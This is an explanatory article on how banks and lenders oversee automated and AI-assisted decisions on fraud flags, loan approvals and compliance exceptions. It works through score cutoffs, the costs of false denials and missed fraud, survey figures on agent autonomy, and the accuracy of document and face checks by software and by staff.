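# Human oversight of AI in financial services: fraud flags, loan approvals and compliance exceptions

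## The decisions, the software and the staff

Banks and lenders use software to judge whether a payment looks like fraud, whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan, and whether a customer or transaction complies with the law and the firm's own rules. The software decides many of these cases alone. It passes others to reviewers, the staff who examine cases the software has scored. These reviewers are fraud analysts, underwriters (who assess loan applications) and compliance investigators. Human oversight of AI covers their work and that of the people who choose, test, adjust and switch off the software.

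### Three decisions

A fraud flag is a mark that software puts on a payment, account or application because it may be fraudulent. Suppose a customer who mostly buys groceries and train tickets near home pays £900 to an electronics seller late at night, using a phone her bank has no record of. The software flags the payment, and the bank holds it, asks her to confirm it or sends it to an analyst. If she made the payment herself, she has to wait and the seller may lose the sale. If a thief made it and the bank let it through, the customer, the bank or the seller bears the loss, depending on the rules for that kind of payment.

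Loan approval is the decision to lend, refuse or offer different terms. For example, a hospital porter might ask to borrow £8,000 to buy a car. It is a false denial if the lender refuses him although he would have repaid, or although his true risk was below the level the lender accepts. He then goes without the car or pays more to borrow elsewhere, and the lender forgoes the interest. If the lender approves him and he cannot keep up the payments, he has a debt and a damaged credit record, and the lender loses money.

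A compliance exception is a case that breaks, or seems to break, a legal or internal rule and needs a recorded decision before it can proceed or be closed. A common example is a new customer who shares a name with someone on a sanctions list, the official register of people and companies with whom firms may not deal. An investigator compares dates of birth and addresses, decides whether the two are the same person and records why. Another example is a series of unexplained cash deposits. If the institution suspects money laundering or another crime, it must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. A loan can also be an exception if it breaks the lender's own policy, such as its rules on the documents an applicant must supply. A customer who is wrongly matched can lose access to an account for days. If the firm misses a true match, it risks penalties, and the crime behind the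 money may harm people who have no dealings with the firm.

### One application, from upload to notice

The porter applies on the lender's website in the evening. He types in his income and address and uploads a payslip, a bank statement and a photograph of his driving licence. Software reads the documents, checks that the payslip matches the income he entered, and looks for signs of forgery. A second program gives the application a fraud score, using details such as the age of his email address and whether other applications came from the same device. A third fetches his credit history and calculates a credit score. A compliance check then compares his name with sanctions lists and the loan with the lender's policy.

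Lenders run these steps in different orders, often with the cheap checks first, and a problem at any step can stop the rest. If every result is clear, the software approves or refuses the loan within seconds. If something is doubtful, such as a blurred payslip or a middling credit score, the application goes into a queue. The firm's exception routing, which may be a set of rules or a model, determines which cases go to staff, to whom and in what order. An underwriter who picks up the porter's file may ask for a clearer payslip, follow the software's recommendation or depart from it, which is called an override. The lender then tells the porter the outcome and, after a refusal, often the main reasons.

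### Scores and cutoffs

A score is a number that ranks cases by how likely some outcome is. For a credit score, the outcome is usually default (a serious failure to pay) within a fixed period, and for a fraud score, it is fraud. The cutoff is the score at which the software's action changes, for example from approve to refuse.

An invented scale shows how the two fit together. Let a score of 600 mean odds of 30 to 1 that the applicant will repay, and let every further 20 points double the odds:

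score = 600 + 20 × log₂(odds ÷ 30)

A score of 620 then means odds of 60 to 1, or a default risk of about 1.6%. A score of 580 means 15 to 1, or about 6.3%. Suppose the lender approves everyone at 620 or above, refuses everyone below 580 and sends the rest to an underwriter. The range between the two cutoffs is the referral band. If the lender raises the upper cutoff to 640, it approves fewer loans without human review and the underwriters have more files to read. If it raises the lower cutoff, it refuses more people outright, including some who would have repaid.

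Even an accurate score describes a group. Among 31 applicants with a score of 600, the lender expects 30 to repay and one to default, but it cannot tell from the score which one will default. A reviewer can improve on the software only by knowing something the score leaves out, such as the reason for a gap in the porter's employment, or by noticing errors in the data behind the score.

### Rules, models, language models and agents

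Rules are the oldest tool. Staff write them, for example to refuse anyone under 18 or to hold any first payment above £5,000 to a new payee. Anyone in the firm can see why a rule was triggered, but a criminal who works out the payment limit can avoid the hold by sending £4,999.

A statistical model takes its weights from past cases. In the simplest common form, logistic regression, each fact about the applicant adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds, and the total becomes the score. Some regression techniques in use for decades could arguably count as AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Newer models pick up combinations of facts. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees, so a new phone can weigh more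 heavily when the customer also changed her address last week. It was the most common model type in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), accounting for 32% of all the AI uses that firms reported. Among the 13 European banks described in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), tree-based models were the main choice for both credit scoring and fraud detection, while neural networks, which pass the data through layers of weighted sums, were used mainly for fraud detection.

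Language models are a type of generative AI, which produces new text or images on request. They can extract an employer's name from a payslip, summarise an alert's history for an investigator or draft a letter. They can also give a wrong figure in fluent prose, and their wording can't serve as a measured probability of default. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a set of slides from the European Central Bank, reports that none of the 13 banks it covers used generative AI to score credit or detect fraud. The banks cited development time, cost and doubts about trustworthiness as reasons for not using it in credit scoring.

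AI agents act on their own. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes them as systems that plan, make decisions and carry out tasks towards a set goal. In compliance work, an agent might open an alert, collect the customer's transactions, search a company register and write up what it found. It might then recommend that an investigator close the alert, or it might close the alert itself. The technical difference is small, often a single permission, but if the agent closes the alert, no person has made the decision.

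### Who looks, and at what

An automatic decision takes effect without any member of staff looking at the case. With a human-in-the-loop, a person reviews and approves an output before it takes effect, as when an underwriter signs off the porter's loan. With a human-on-the-loop, a person monitors the system as it acts and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. A fraud manager who watches the share of payments the software is blocking has this role only if they can act, such as by moving the cutoff or turning the model off, without waiting until Monday for permission. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's note, reports a proposal for a finer scale with five roles for the user of an agent, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

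The ECB found that banks interpreted "human in the loop" in different ways, and that in some cases the person only explained credit decisions to customers who asked. Under the definitions above, those decisions are automatic. Even when a person does approve decisions, oversight can be weak if reviewers accept the software's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

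Oversight of a single case and oversight of the whole system catch different faults. Suppose the document software misreads payslips from one large employer and understates everyone's pay by a fifth. An underwriter who receives one of these files may notice and correct the error, but she never sees the applicants whom the software refused outright for the same reason. An analyst who compares refusal rates across employers would find the pattern but would miss an error that affected only one applicant. System oversight includes testing before launch, regular monitoring, checks on samples of automatic decisions and the power to stop the software. No bank in the ECB's sample let its models go on learning after deployment, which makes oversight easier because the model in use stays the one that staff tested. A fixed model can still become less accurate as applicants and fraudsters change.

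British firms appear more likely to check AI systems before launch than after it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval and pre-deployment review were widespread in the autumn 2026 survey. Only around half of the firms that answered in full reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic review.

Agents add to the pressure on system oversight, because having a person approve each step removes most of the speed that made the agent attractive. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants at meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 said agents challenged the idea of a human-in-the-loop. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems may do. Members of another Bank forum suggested predefined circuit breakers for some higher-risk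 uses, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). A circuit breaker halts a system when a measure, such as the number of payments it has released in an hour, passes a set limit.

### How far firms have automated these decisions

AI is now common in both fraud and credit work. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, April 2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions. Of the financial firms, 57% were using AI to detect fraud and 54% to model credit risk, but both figures include firms that had only piloted it. In the United States, GAO's May 2025 report lists assessing credit, detecting illicit transactions, recognising fake identity documents and sanctions screening among current uses. It adds that institutions were more cautious where they needed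 high reliability or a clear explanation. The report draws on documents and interviews, including interviews with only four deposit-taking institutions, and GAO warned against generalising from them.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October 2026, has the most recent official figures. It reports the fourth survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers. Of the 196 firms that took part, 86% used AI and 105 answered the detailed questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the survey, gives the following shares of those 105 firms that had deployed each kind of agent; a firm could report more than one.

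| What the agent may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9% of the firms surveyed used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive tasks such as starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. Agents were more common in less sensitive customer-facing work, with 16% of firms using them to handle automated communications with customers. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the survey describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector. A few large firms also weigh heavily in the results. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten biggest users accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported.

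The 2% figure counts firms that have a certain kind of agent, so it doesn't show that people still decide nearly every case. A credit model with two fixed cutoffs can refuse thousands of applicants a week without being an agent. The Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms measured automated decision-making more directly. In that survey, 55% of AI uses involved some degree of automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous. But the survey counted each use once, so a model that handles a million card payments a day had the same weight as a tool that sorts a department's email.

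The ECB's workshops provide better evidence on the decisions themselves, though from a very small group. Between May and August 2025, supervisors met 13 banks headquartered in nine European countries; ten used AI for credit scoring and ten for fraud detection. The banks described their own practice, and Singh and colleagues, who work for the ECB and two national central banks, caution against extending the results to the sector. In credit, the models supported human decisions except on small retail loans. The ECB describes banks as automating those loans "sometimes" in its summary but "often" on a later slide in the same set, so it is unclear how common this was even among the 13 banks. Some banks required more human oversight for larger or riskier loans and more complex products. In fraud detection, the models worked in real time and sent alerts to investigators. Every bank involved people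 in that process, but at some banks they became involved only afterwards, for instance when a customer complained.

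## What false denials and missed fraud cost

A lender makes an error when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid or approves one who later defaults. With payments, the equivalent errors are blocking a legitimate payment and allowing a fraudulent one. In both cases, the two errors harm different people.

| | The case was good | The case was bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm lets it through** | The customer gets the loan or makes the payment, and the firm earns its margin | The lender loses money on a default and the borrower keeps the debt; a missed fraud costs the victim, the bank or the seller |
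| **The firm stops it** | The customer goes without, waits or pays more elsewhere, and the firm loses income | The firm avoids a loss |

The firm's accounts leave out most of the harm that wrong decisions do to customers. A hospital porter who is wrongly refused a car loan may lose a job he can only reach by car. A payment held for an hour is a nuisance, but a wrongly frozen account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. A cutoff that suits the firm can therefore be too strict for its customers.

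### Where the credit cutoff comes from

Let p be the probability that an applicant defaults, G the lender's gain if he repays and L its loss if he doesn't. The expected profit from approving him is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Refusing him earns nothing, so the lender should approve whenever this expression is above zero, which means whenever

p < G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose the lender would earn £1,000 on the porter's loan if he repaid it and lose £5,000 if he defaulted. The cutoff is a default risk of 1,000 ÷ 6,000, or 16.7%. At that risk, five in six applicants repay, earning the lender £5,000 in total, and the sixth defaults, losing it £5,000. On the invented score scale used earlier, odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a score of about 548. The lender in that example refused everyone below 580, where the default risk is 6.3%, so it was acting as if a default cost 15 times what a repaid loan earned.

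Suppose the porter's true risk is 10%, but the software scores him at 20%, perhaps because it misread his payslip. At 20%, approval would lose an expected £200 (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 5,000), so the software refuses him. At his true risk, approval would have earned the lender an expected £400 (0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000), which is also the most it should spend on a review that would correct the error. A scoring error matters only if it moves the applicant across the cutoff. If the software had scored him at 15%, the score would still have been wrong, but his car loan would have been approved.

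The number of false denials can differ greatly depending on whether they are counted by outcome or by true risk. Suppose a lender refuses 100 applicants whose true risk is 20%. Eighty of them would have repaid, so there are 80 false denials by outcome. But there are none by true risk, because every applicant was above the lender's cutoff, and refusing all 100 saves the lender £20,000. An estimate of how many applicants a lender wrongly refuses therefore means little without knowing which count it uses.

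### Why most fraud flags are wrong

Fraud is rare, so most of the payments that fraud software flags are honest, even when the software is accurate. Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its software catches 90% of the frauds and flags 1% of the honest payments. That produces 900 true flags and 9,990 false ones (1% of 999,000), so about one flag in 12 is right. If fraud were half as common and the software just as good, about one in 23 would be right. The same arithmetic applies to money-laundering alerts.

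A bank can have good reason to accept such odds. The reasoning behind the credit cutoff applies here with different payoffs. If stopping an honest payment costs C and missing a fraud costs F, the bank should flag a payment when the probability of fraud is above C ÷ (C + F). For a £900 payment, with a cost of £10 in staff time and irritation for stopping an honest one, the threshold is 1.1%, so the bank should stop the payment even if it is almost 99% likely to be honest.

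The bank can move the cutoff in either direction. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same software.

| Cutoff | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest payments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 70% of frauds, flags 0.2% of honest payments | 700 | 300 | 1,998 | about 1 in 4 |
| Original: 90% and 1% | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | about 1 in 12 |
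| Stricter: 95% and 3% | 950 | 50 | 29,970 | about 1 in 33 |

Tightening the cutoff brings diminishing returns. Moving from the looser cutoff to the original one catches 200 more frauds and interrupts 40 honest customers for each extra fraud caught. Tightening it again catches only 50 more and interrupts about 400 honest customers for each. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much a typical fraud costs.

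### What fraud costs, and who pays

In Britain, criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). UK Finance, the banks' trade body, compiles the figures from its members' reports. It recorded 4.06 million cases, up 11%. A case is a defrauded card or account, so a person who loses money on two cards counts twice. The losses are measured before any money is recovered, and the case count excludes failed attempts.

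The total combines two types of fraud. In unauthorised fraud, someone other than the customer makes the payment, usually with stolen card details. It accounted for £703.4 million across 3.81 million cases, or about £184 a case. In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal tricks the customer into making the payment. There were only 248,070 cases, but they cost £576.4 million, or about £2,300 each, and losses from this type rose by 19% in a year.

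Card fraud has become more frequent, but the average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. The stricter cutoff in the table above interrupts 400 customers for each extra fraud it catches. In 2015 it would have paid for itself if a false flag cost the bank less than about £1. In 2025 a false flag would have to cost less than 40p. A bank can justify questioning far more honest customers to stop a £2,300 transfer in a case of authorised fraud.

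Banks refund almost all victims of card fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms have also had to refund victims who made the transfer themselves, up to £85,000 per case, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. The scheme doesn't cover payments abroad. UK Finance puts refunds in the scheme's first year at 88% of the losses within its scope. Across all authorised fraud in 2025, banks returned a smaller share, £354.3 million or 61% of the money lost, according to the figures in City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, and victims bore most of the rest.

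UK Finance also reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. This figure is less certain than the figure for losses. Blocked payments never went through, so the total must rest partly on the banks' own judgement of what they stopped.

### Errors that leave no trace

Missed fraud and loan defaults are usually discovered, because a cardholder sees a strange payment on her statement or a borrower stops paying. UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance scams sometimes take years to realise what has happened. It records each loss in the year the fraud is confirmed, so part of its 2025 total comes from payments that banks let through in earlier years.

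False denials rarely come to light. The lender that refused the porter has no repayment record to compare with its forecast, and in its data he looks the same as an applicant it was right to refuse. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome, or "label", exists only for the cases the firm selected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that arises in fraud detection. Three of its four authors worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud software. In the scheme they discuss, an honest purchase that goes through earns revenue and a fraudulent one brings a loss, but a declined purchase counts as zero whether or not it was honest, so a wrongful decline never shows up as a mistake.

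A firm has an incentive to be strict, because a manager who tightens the credit cutoff sees defaults fall with no matching rise in recorded errors, and a reviewer who refuses too many people looks careful. The lender then trains its next model on the applicants it approved, so the new model has the least data on the kinds of people refused under the old one.

If a bank holds a flagged payment and the customer confirms it when asked, the bank learns that the flag was false. If the bank declines the payment outright, it finds out only if she complains.

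Figures on wrongly declined payments are weak. UK Finance says the industry has put more hurdles in front of criminals "without creating friction for consumers", but its report has no chapter on legitimate payments that banks stopped. Most other estimates come from consultancies and sellers of fraud software, who have an interest in a large number. Surveys also can't fully solve the problem of what to count. If a shopper's card fails three times and she then pays with another card, there have been three declines but the shop has lost no sale. Counting declines therefore makes the cost look enormous, while an estimate of lost sales depends on guessing what each shopper did next. None of these totals is as well measured as fraud losses.

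### How lenders estimate what they cannot see

One common approach is to test the score only on approved applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, point out that this can mislead because lenders do not approve loans at random, so a score may perform differently among the people they turned down. Methods for filling this gap are called reject inference. In the simplest form, the lender applies its model to refused applicants and assumes they would have behaved like approved applicants with similar data. This assumption fails when an underwriter refused someone for a good reason that never reached the database.

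A better method is to track how refused applicants handle their other debts. Blattner and Nelson did this for American mortgage applicants, using credit records. Of those who applied and did not get a mortgage, 91% had some other credit product. Within two years, 36% of that group had fallen at least 90 days behind on some debt, compared with about 10% of accepted applicants. Most of the refused group therefore kept up with their existing debts, but that doesn't prove they would have kept up with a mortgage. Among approved borrowers, for whom both outcomes are visible, only 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on another debt also did so on their mortgage, and delinquency on other debts identified just 35% of the mortgage delinquencies. The data also count anyone who applied and had no new mortgage within three quarters as refused, which would include people who changed their minds.

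Lenders can also learn from periods when they happened to be more lenient. Under the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, American regulators regularly examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks make more loans there shortly before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans in such a period and sees three extra defaults, the borrowers who only just qualified have a default rate of about 30%. Blattner and Nelson used this method and found that these borrowers were riskier than the average approved borrower, but often not by much. For example, the default rates were 6.3% against 4.2% for white non-Hispanic applicants, and 6.9% against 5.5% for minority applicants.

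Leitão and colleagues note that a firm can compare reviewers without knowing how the cases they refused would have turned out. If two analysts decline the same share of similar purchases, the one who lets fewer frauds through is the better judge. But this comparison doesn't show how many honest purchases either analyst stopped. To measure that directly, the firm has to approve some cases it would normally refuse and see how they turn out.

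### A second look at refused borrowers

A South African lender did this in 2004, working with Karlan and Zinman (*Expanding Credit Access*, 2008). The lender was one of the country's largest micro-lenders and made small four-month loans at an annual rate of about 200%. A credit score screened out the worst applications and produced a recommendation. Branch staff made the final decision, and managers suspected they were too cautious.

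For two months, staff at eight branches sorted the applicants they refused into hopeless and marginal cases. Of the roughly 3,000 new customers who applied, staff approved 1,405 and judged 705 hopeless and 787 marginal. A computer then randomly selected 325 of the marginal applicants for approval, while the other 462 remained refused. Applicants did not know about the experiment. Managers told staff to follow the computer's selections, but staff pay still depended partly on how loans performed, and only 53% of the 325 received loans.

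By the following May, 71.5% of these second-look borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those whom staff had approved in the ordinary way. A borrower who took 1,000 rand owed 1,470 back, so the lender gained 470 rand if the borrower repaid in full and lost 1,000 if the borrower paid nothing. Ignoring staff costs and part payments, the cutoff formula gives a break-even failure rate of 32%, and the second-look group's rate was 28.5%. Karlan and Zinman estimate that each of these loans earned about 201 rand ($32) after staff time, compared with 284 rand for an ordinary loan. They call the exact amounts speculative, and the difference between the two could be chance. The evidence that the lender had been refusing profitable customers is stronger than the evidence on how profitable they were.

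Among applicants with low credit scores, the staff's original choices look worse still. Of the 85 low-scoring borrowers who were initially refused but got loans on a second look, 75% repaid in full, compared with 69% of the 295 low-scorers whom staff had approved at first. These samples are too small to show that the refused applicants were better risks, but they provide no evidence that staff could tell good risks from bad in this group. The experiment does not show how much of the error came from the credit score and how much from the staff.

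The refusals also harmed applicants in ways the lender's own accounts could not show. A survey firm that did not know about the experiment interviewed 626 of the 787 households six to twelve months later. Applicants whom the computer had picked for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. However, these applicants scored somewhat worse on measures of stress and depression. The comparisons include applicants whom staff refused again, so the effect of actually receiving a loan was roughly twice as large.

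The result is of limited use to other lenders for two reasons. First, staff chose which of the 325 to fund, so the repayment rate covers only the better-looking half of the marginal group and none of the hopeless cases. Second, a lender charging 200% interest can absorb defaults that would ruin a mortgage bank. A lender with a cutoff of 6% might lose money by reconsidering similar people.

### Thin files and noisy scores

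False denials also fall more heavily on people with thin credit files, meaning few past loans or a short history, because their scores are less reliable. Suppose the porter's true risk is 10% but his file contains only a phone contract. A sensible lender gives such a file little weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants. If that average is 25% and the lender gives his own record one-third of the weight, it estimates his risk at 20% and denies him at a cutoff of 16.7%. The lender's arithmetic is correct, but it lacks the information that would distinguish him from riskier applicants.

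Blattner and Nelson used credit records for 50 million people to test VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, in the American mortgage market. They measured how often it ranked someone who kept up with their debts above someone who fell seriously behind. Random guessing would get this right 50% of the time. The score was right 86% of the time for non-minority applicants and 81% for minority applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was right 79% of the time, compared with 87% for the rest. Accuracy also rose with the number of accounts on file, from 72% for people with one or two to 85% for those with 10 to 14.

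The researchers built separate models for each group and gave minority applicants more weight in the training data, but the gaps barely changed. Differences in the credit files, such as how much credit history they held and whether they included past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on record, perhaps because their incomes are more exposed to shocks that can't be predicted from a credit file.

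To estimate how often noise leads to wrong decisions, Blattner and Nelson then modelled a lender that sees the credit score plus everything else in the application. They count a denial as false if the lender would have approved the applicant had it known their actual probability of default. The last column shows the share of false denials if the lender had only the score.

| Applicants | Refusals that were wrong | Approvals that were wrong | Wrong refusals using the score alone |
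|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9.7% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Non-minority | 3.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Low income | 6.2% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| Higher income | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.7% |

Noise produces both errors, since it hides risky applicants as well as safe ones. In the last column, information beyond the score did little for applicants with good files, but it halved the share of wrong refusals among those on low incomes. This matters for human review because an underwriter can gather some of that information by talking to a customer. But software can read much of it just as well, such as the size of the loan relative to the house, and the model does not separate the two kinds of information.

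In another simulation, the researchers made the score as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. Minority applicants' approval rate rose from 37% to 45%, closing about half of the gap with non-minority applicants, and their share of wrong refusals fell to 6.0%. But more accurate scores can reveal risk as well as creditworthiness. For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by less than one percentage point. Wrong approvals fell, but the share of wrong refusals rose from 6.2% to 8.6%.

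These percentages come from a model and depend on its assumptions about how true risk is distributed and about competition between lenders. The estimates for low-income applicants are the least reliable because the examination-timing method worked least well for them. The direct finding that the score ranks people with thin files less accurately does not depend on those assumptions.

Refusing a loan to an applicant with little credit history also keeps that applicant from building a record of repayment. A year after Karlan and Zinman's experiment in South Africa, surveyed applicants whom the computer had picked for approval were 7.6 percentage points more likely than the others to have a credit score. Among applicants who had a score, those picked for approval scored no lower than the others.

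## How documents are checked by software and by staff

When an applicant has a thin credit file, the lender relies heavily on his documents. The hospital porter uploads a driving licence, a payslip and a bank statement. The lender needs to know whether each document is genuine, belongs to him and is accurate.

A document can pass on two of these points and fail on the third. A stolen licence is genuine and its details are true, but it belongs to someone else. A payslip from a job the porter left last spring is genuine and his, but it no longer shows what he earns. If he loses a payslip and types out a copy with the correct figures, the copy is true and describes him, but it isn't genuine.

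The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes three checks in SP 800-63-4, its rules for checking identity online. In the volume on enrolling new users, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) uses "evidence validation" for testing the document, "attribute validation" for checking details such as a date of birth against outside records, and "identity verification" for linking the document to the person who presents it. NIST wrote the rules for federal agencies and the firms that check identities for them, and banks may adopt them voluntarily. The rules cover identity documents, so a lender has to devise its own tests for payslips.

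### From a photograph to data

Lenders combine and order the steps below differently. The face match and the test for a live person apply only to documents with a photograph.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A document in front of a phone camera, or an uploaded file | An image | Glare, blur or a missing corner |
| Classification | The image | A document type, such as a payslip or a particular licence design | The software doesn't know the design or mistakes it for another |
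| Text extraction | The image and its type | Named fields, such as date of birth or take-home pay | A misread digit, or the right number in the wrong field |
| Authenticity tests | The image, the fields and a model of the real document | A score, or a pass or fail for each test | A forgery passes, or a worn genuine document fails |
| Comparison with records | The fields | A match, a partial match or no match | The outside record is old, wrong or missing |
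| Face match | The photograph on the document and a new selfie | A similarity score | The photograph is old, or an impostor looks like the owner |
| Test for a live person | The selfie or a short video | A judgement that a real person is present, or not | The software refuses a real person or accepts an imitation |

Licences are easier for software to read than payslips. Each issuer uses a few known designs, and many licences repeat the printed details in a barcode. Under the NIST rules, software that inspects these licences must compare the printed details with the barcode. A payslip has no barcode, and its layout varies with the employer's payroll system, so the software has to work out which of several amounts is take-home pay.

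Small error rates add up on long documents. If software reads 99.5% of amounts correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads all 150 amounts on a three-month bank statement correctly is 0.995¹⁵⁰, or about 47%. To interpret a supplier's accuracy figure, a lender therefore needs to know whether it refers to single amounts or whole documents.

Software can catch many reading mistakes by checking the arithmetic. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous balance plus money in and minus money out. If an amount is misread, the sum fails at that line, and the software can read the line again or show it to a reviewer. The same check can catch a plausible figure that a language model supplies but that isn't on the page. It does not catch a misread employer's name, and correct sums do not prove that a statement is genuine.

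### Is the document genuine?

The software checks the layout of a photographed licence and looks for the expected security features and signs of alteration. A passport with a chip allows a stronger test, because the issuer has signed the data digitally and the software can verify that nobody has changed it since. Ordinary payslips and bank statements have no such protection. With the applicant's permission, a lender can get the transactions directly from the bank instead of relying on an image.

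In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven commercial systems on identity documents from Maryland and California and on fraudulent documents from an investigators' laboratory. Four systems did not meet DHS's minimum standard for accepting genuine documents, and five did not meet its standard for rejecting fraudulent ones, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only one system met both standards. Microblink, a vendor that took part, has published its own results, shown in the first row below. The other two rows show systems that DHS identified only by number.

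| System | Genuine documents refused | Fraudulent documents accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| Number 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Number 4 | more than 97% | more than 10% |

System 4 refused almost every honest applicant and still accepted at least a tenth of the fakes. If 10,000 people applied through each of the other two systems and 100 of them used fraudulent documents, System 5 would refuse about 59 honest applicants and miss 14 fakes, while Microblink's system would refuse about 312 honest applicants and miss one fake. Microblink's system would therefore stop 13 more fakes than System 5 but refuse about 250 more honest applicants, or nearly 20 for each extra fake stopped.

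Temoshok and colleagues allow each error rate to be as high as 10%. If both were that high, only one in 12 refusals among the same 10,000 applications would be correct, about the same share as in the earlier payment-flag example. At those error rates, a failed document test justifies further checks but is a poor reason to refuse an applicant.

The DHS figures come from a few systems and from documents issued by two states, so they may not apply to other systems or states. DHS withheld the document error rates from an earlier round, which one official called "quite large", according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. Accuracy in that round varied with the document type, the issuing state and the phone used to take the picture. None of these tests included payslips or bank statements, so they give no error rate for the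 financial documents in the porter's file.

### Does it belong to this person?

Face-matching software converts each face into a set of numbers and measures how close the two sets are. The firm chooses how close they must be to count as a match. Temoshok and colleagues require software that accepts the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 comparisons and rejects the right person no more than once in 100. They also require the test for a live person to stop more than 93% of impersonation attempts.

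Vendors did better at matching faces than at judging documents. DHS tested selfie matching with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten of the 16 systems met all of DHS's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Systems that check for a live person varied more in how often they refused real people, from fewer than 0.5% for one system to 6% for another, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*.

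A firm may send failed face matches to staff, but people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers in the Sydney passport office. Students walked up to each officer's desk and presented a card, which brought up a photograph of either themselves or a similar-looking student. The officers had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph matched the student. They wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones.

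The task was easier than real work because the photographs were only days old and the researchers chose each impostor from a small, varied group of students, whereas a criminal can look for a closer resemblance. Two years later, the researchers gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs taken at different times. Across both groups, participants recognised that two pictures showed the same person only 71% of the time. Manual checks may therefore often reject honest customers whose photographs are old.

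The officers in the study had spent an average of more than eight years in the job, but length of service did not predict accuracy. On a standard test, they scored 79%, compared with 81% for the general population. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out when they were wrong and so have little chance to learn. Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% where guessing would score 50%. The researchers therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability at the task.

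Officers did worse still when software gave them a list of possible matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), untrained students made errors on more than half of these lists, and passport officers who checked about 60 lists a day did no better. A lender faces this harder task when it searches its existing customers for someone who has applied under another name. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) also cites earlier studies in which people became worse at spotting impostors during long sessions and under time pressure.

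These studies are old, but they measured human ability, which is less likely to change than software. Their images differed from those in the DHS tests, so the human and software error rates aren't directly comparable, but a 14% acceptance rate for impostors is far higher than one in 10,000. A reviewer who only looks at the same two pictures again may make a good software result worse. Obtaining another document or speaking to the applicant would add more.

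A payslip has no photo, so the lender compares its name, address and account details with the licence and the application. The lender can check that a bank account belongs to the porter by sending it a few pence and asking him how much arrived. Temoshok and colleagues accept this method, but they forbid firms to verify identity by asking personal questions, though firms may still use such questions as an extra fraud check.

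### Is what it says true?

Firms can use outside records to confirm details that a document cannot prove by itself. For American driving licences, they can submit the details to a service run by the association of state motor vehicle departments. The service returns a flag showing whether the details match the issuer's file, as described in the Maryland Motor Vehicle Administration's *Updated MDID Request Process*. A match shows that a licence with those details exists, but the details would also match if a thief had copied them from a stolen licence.

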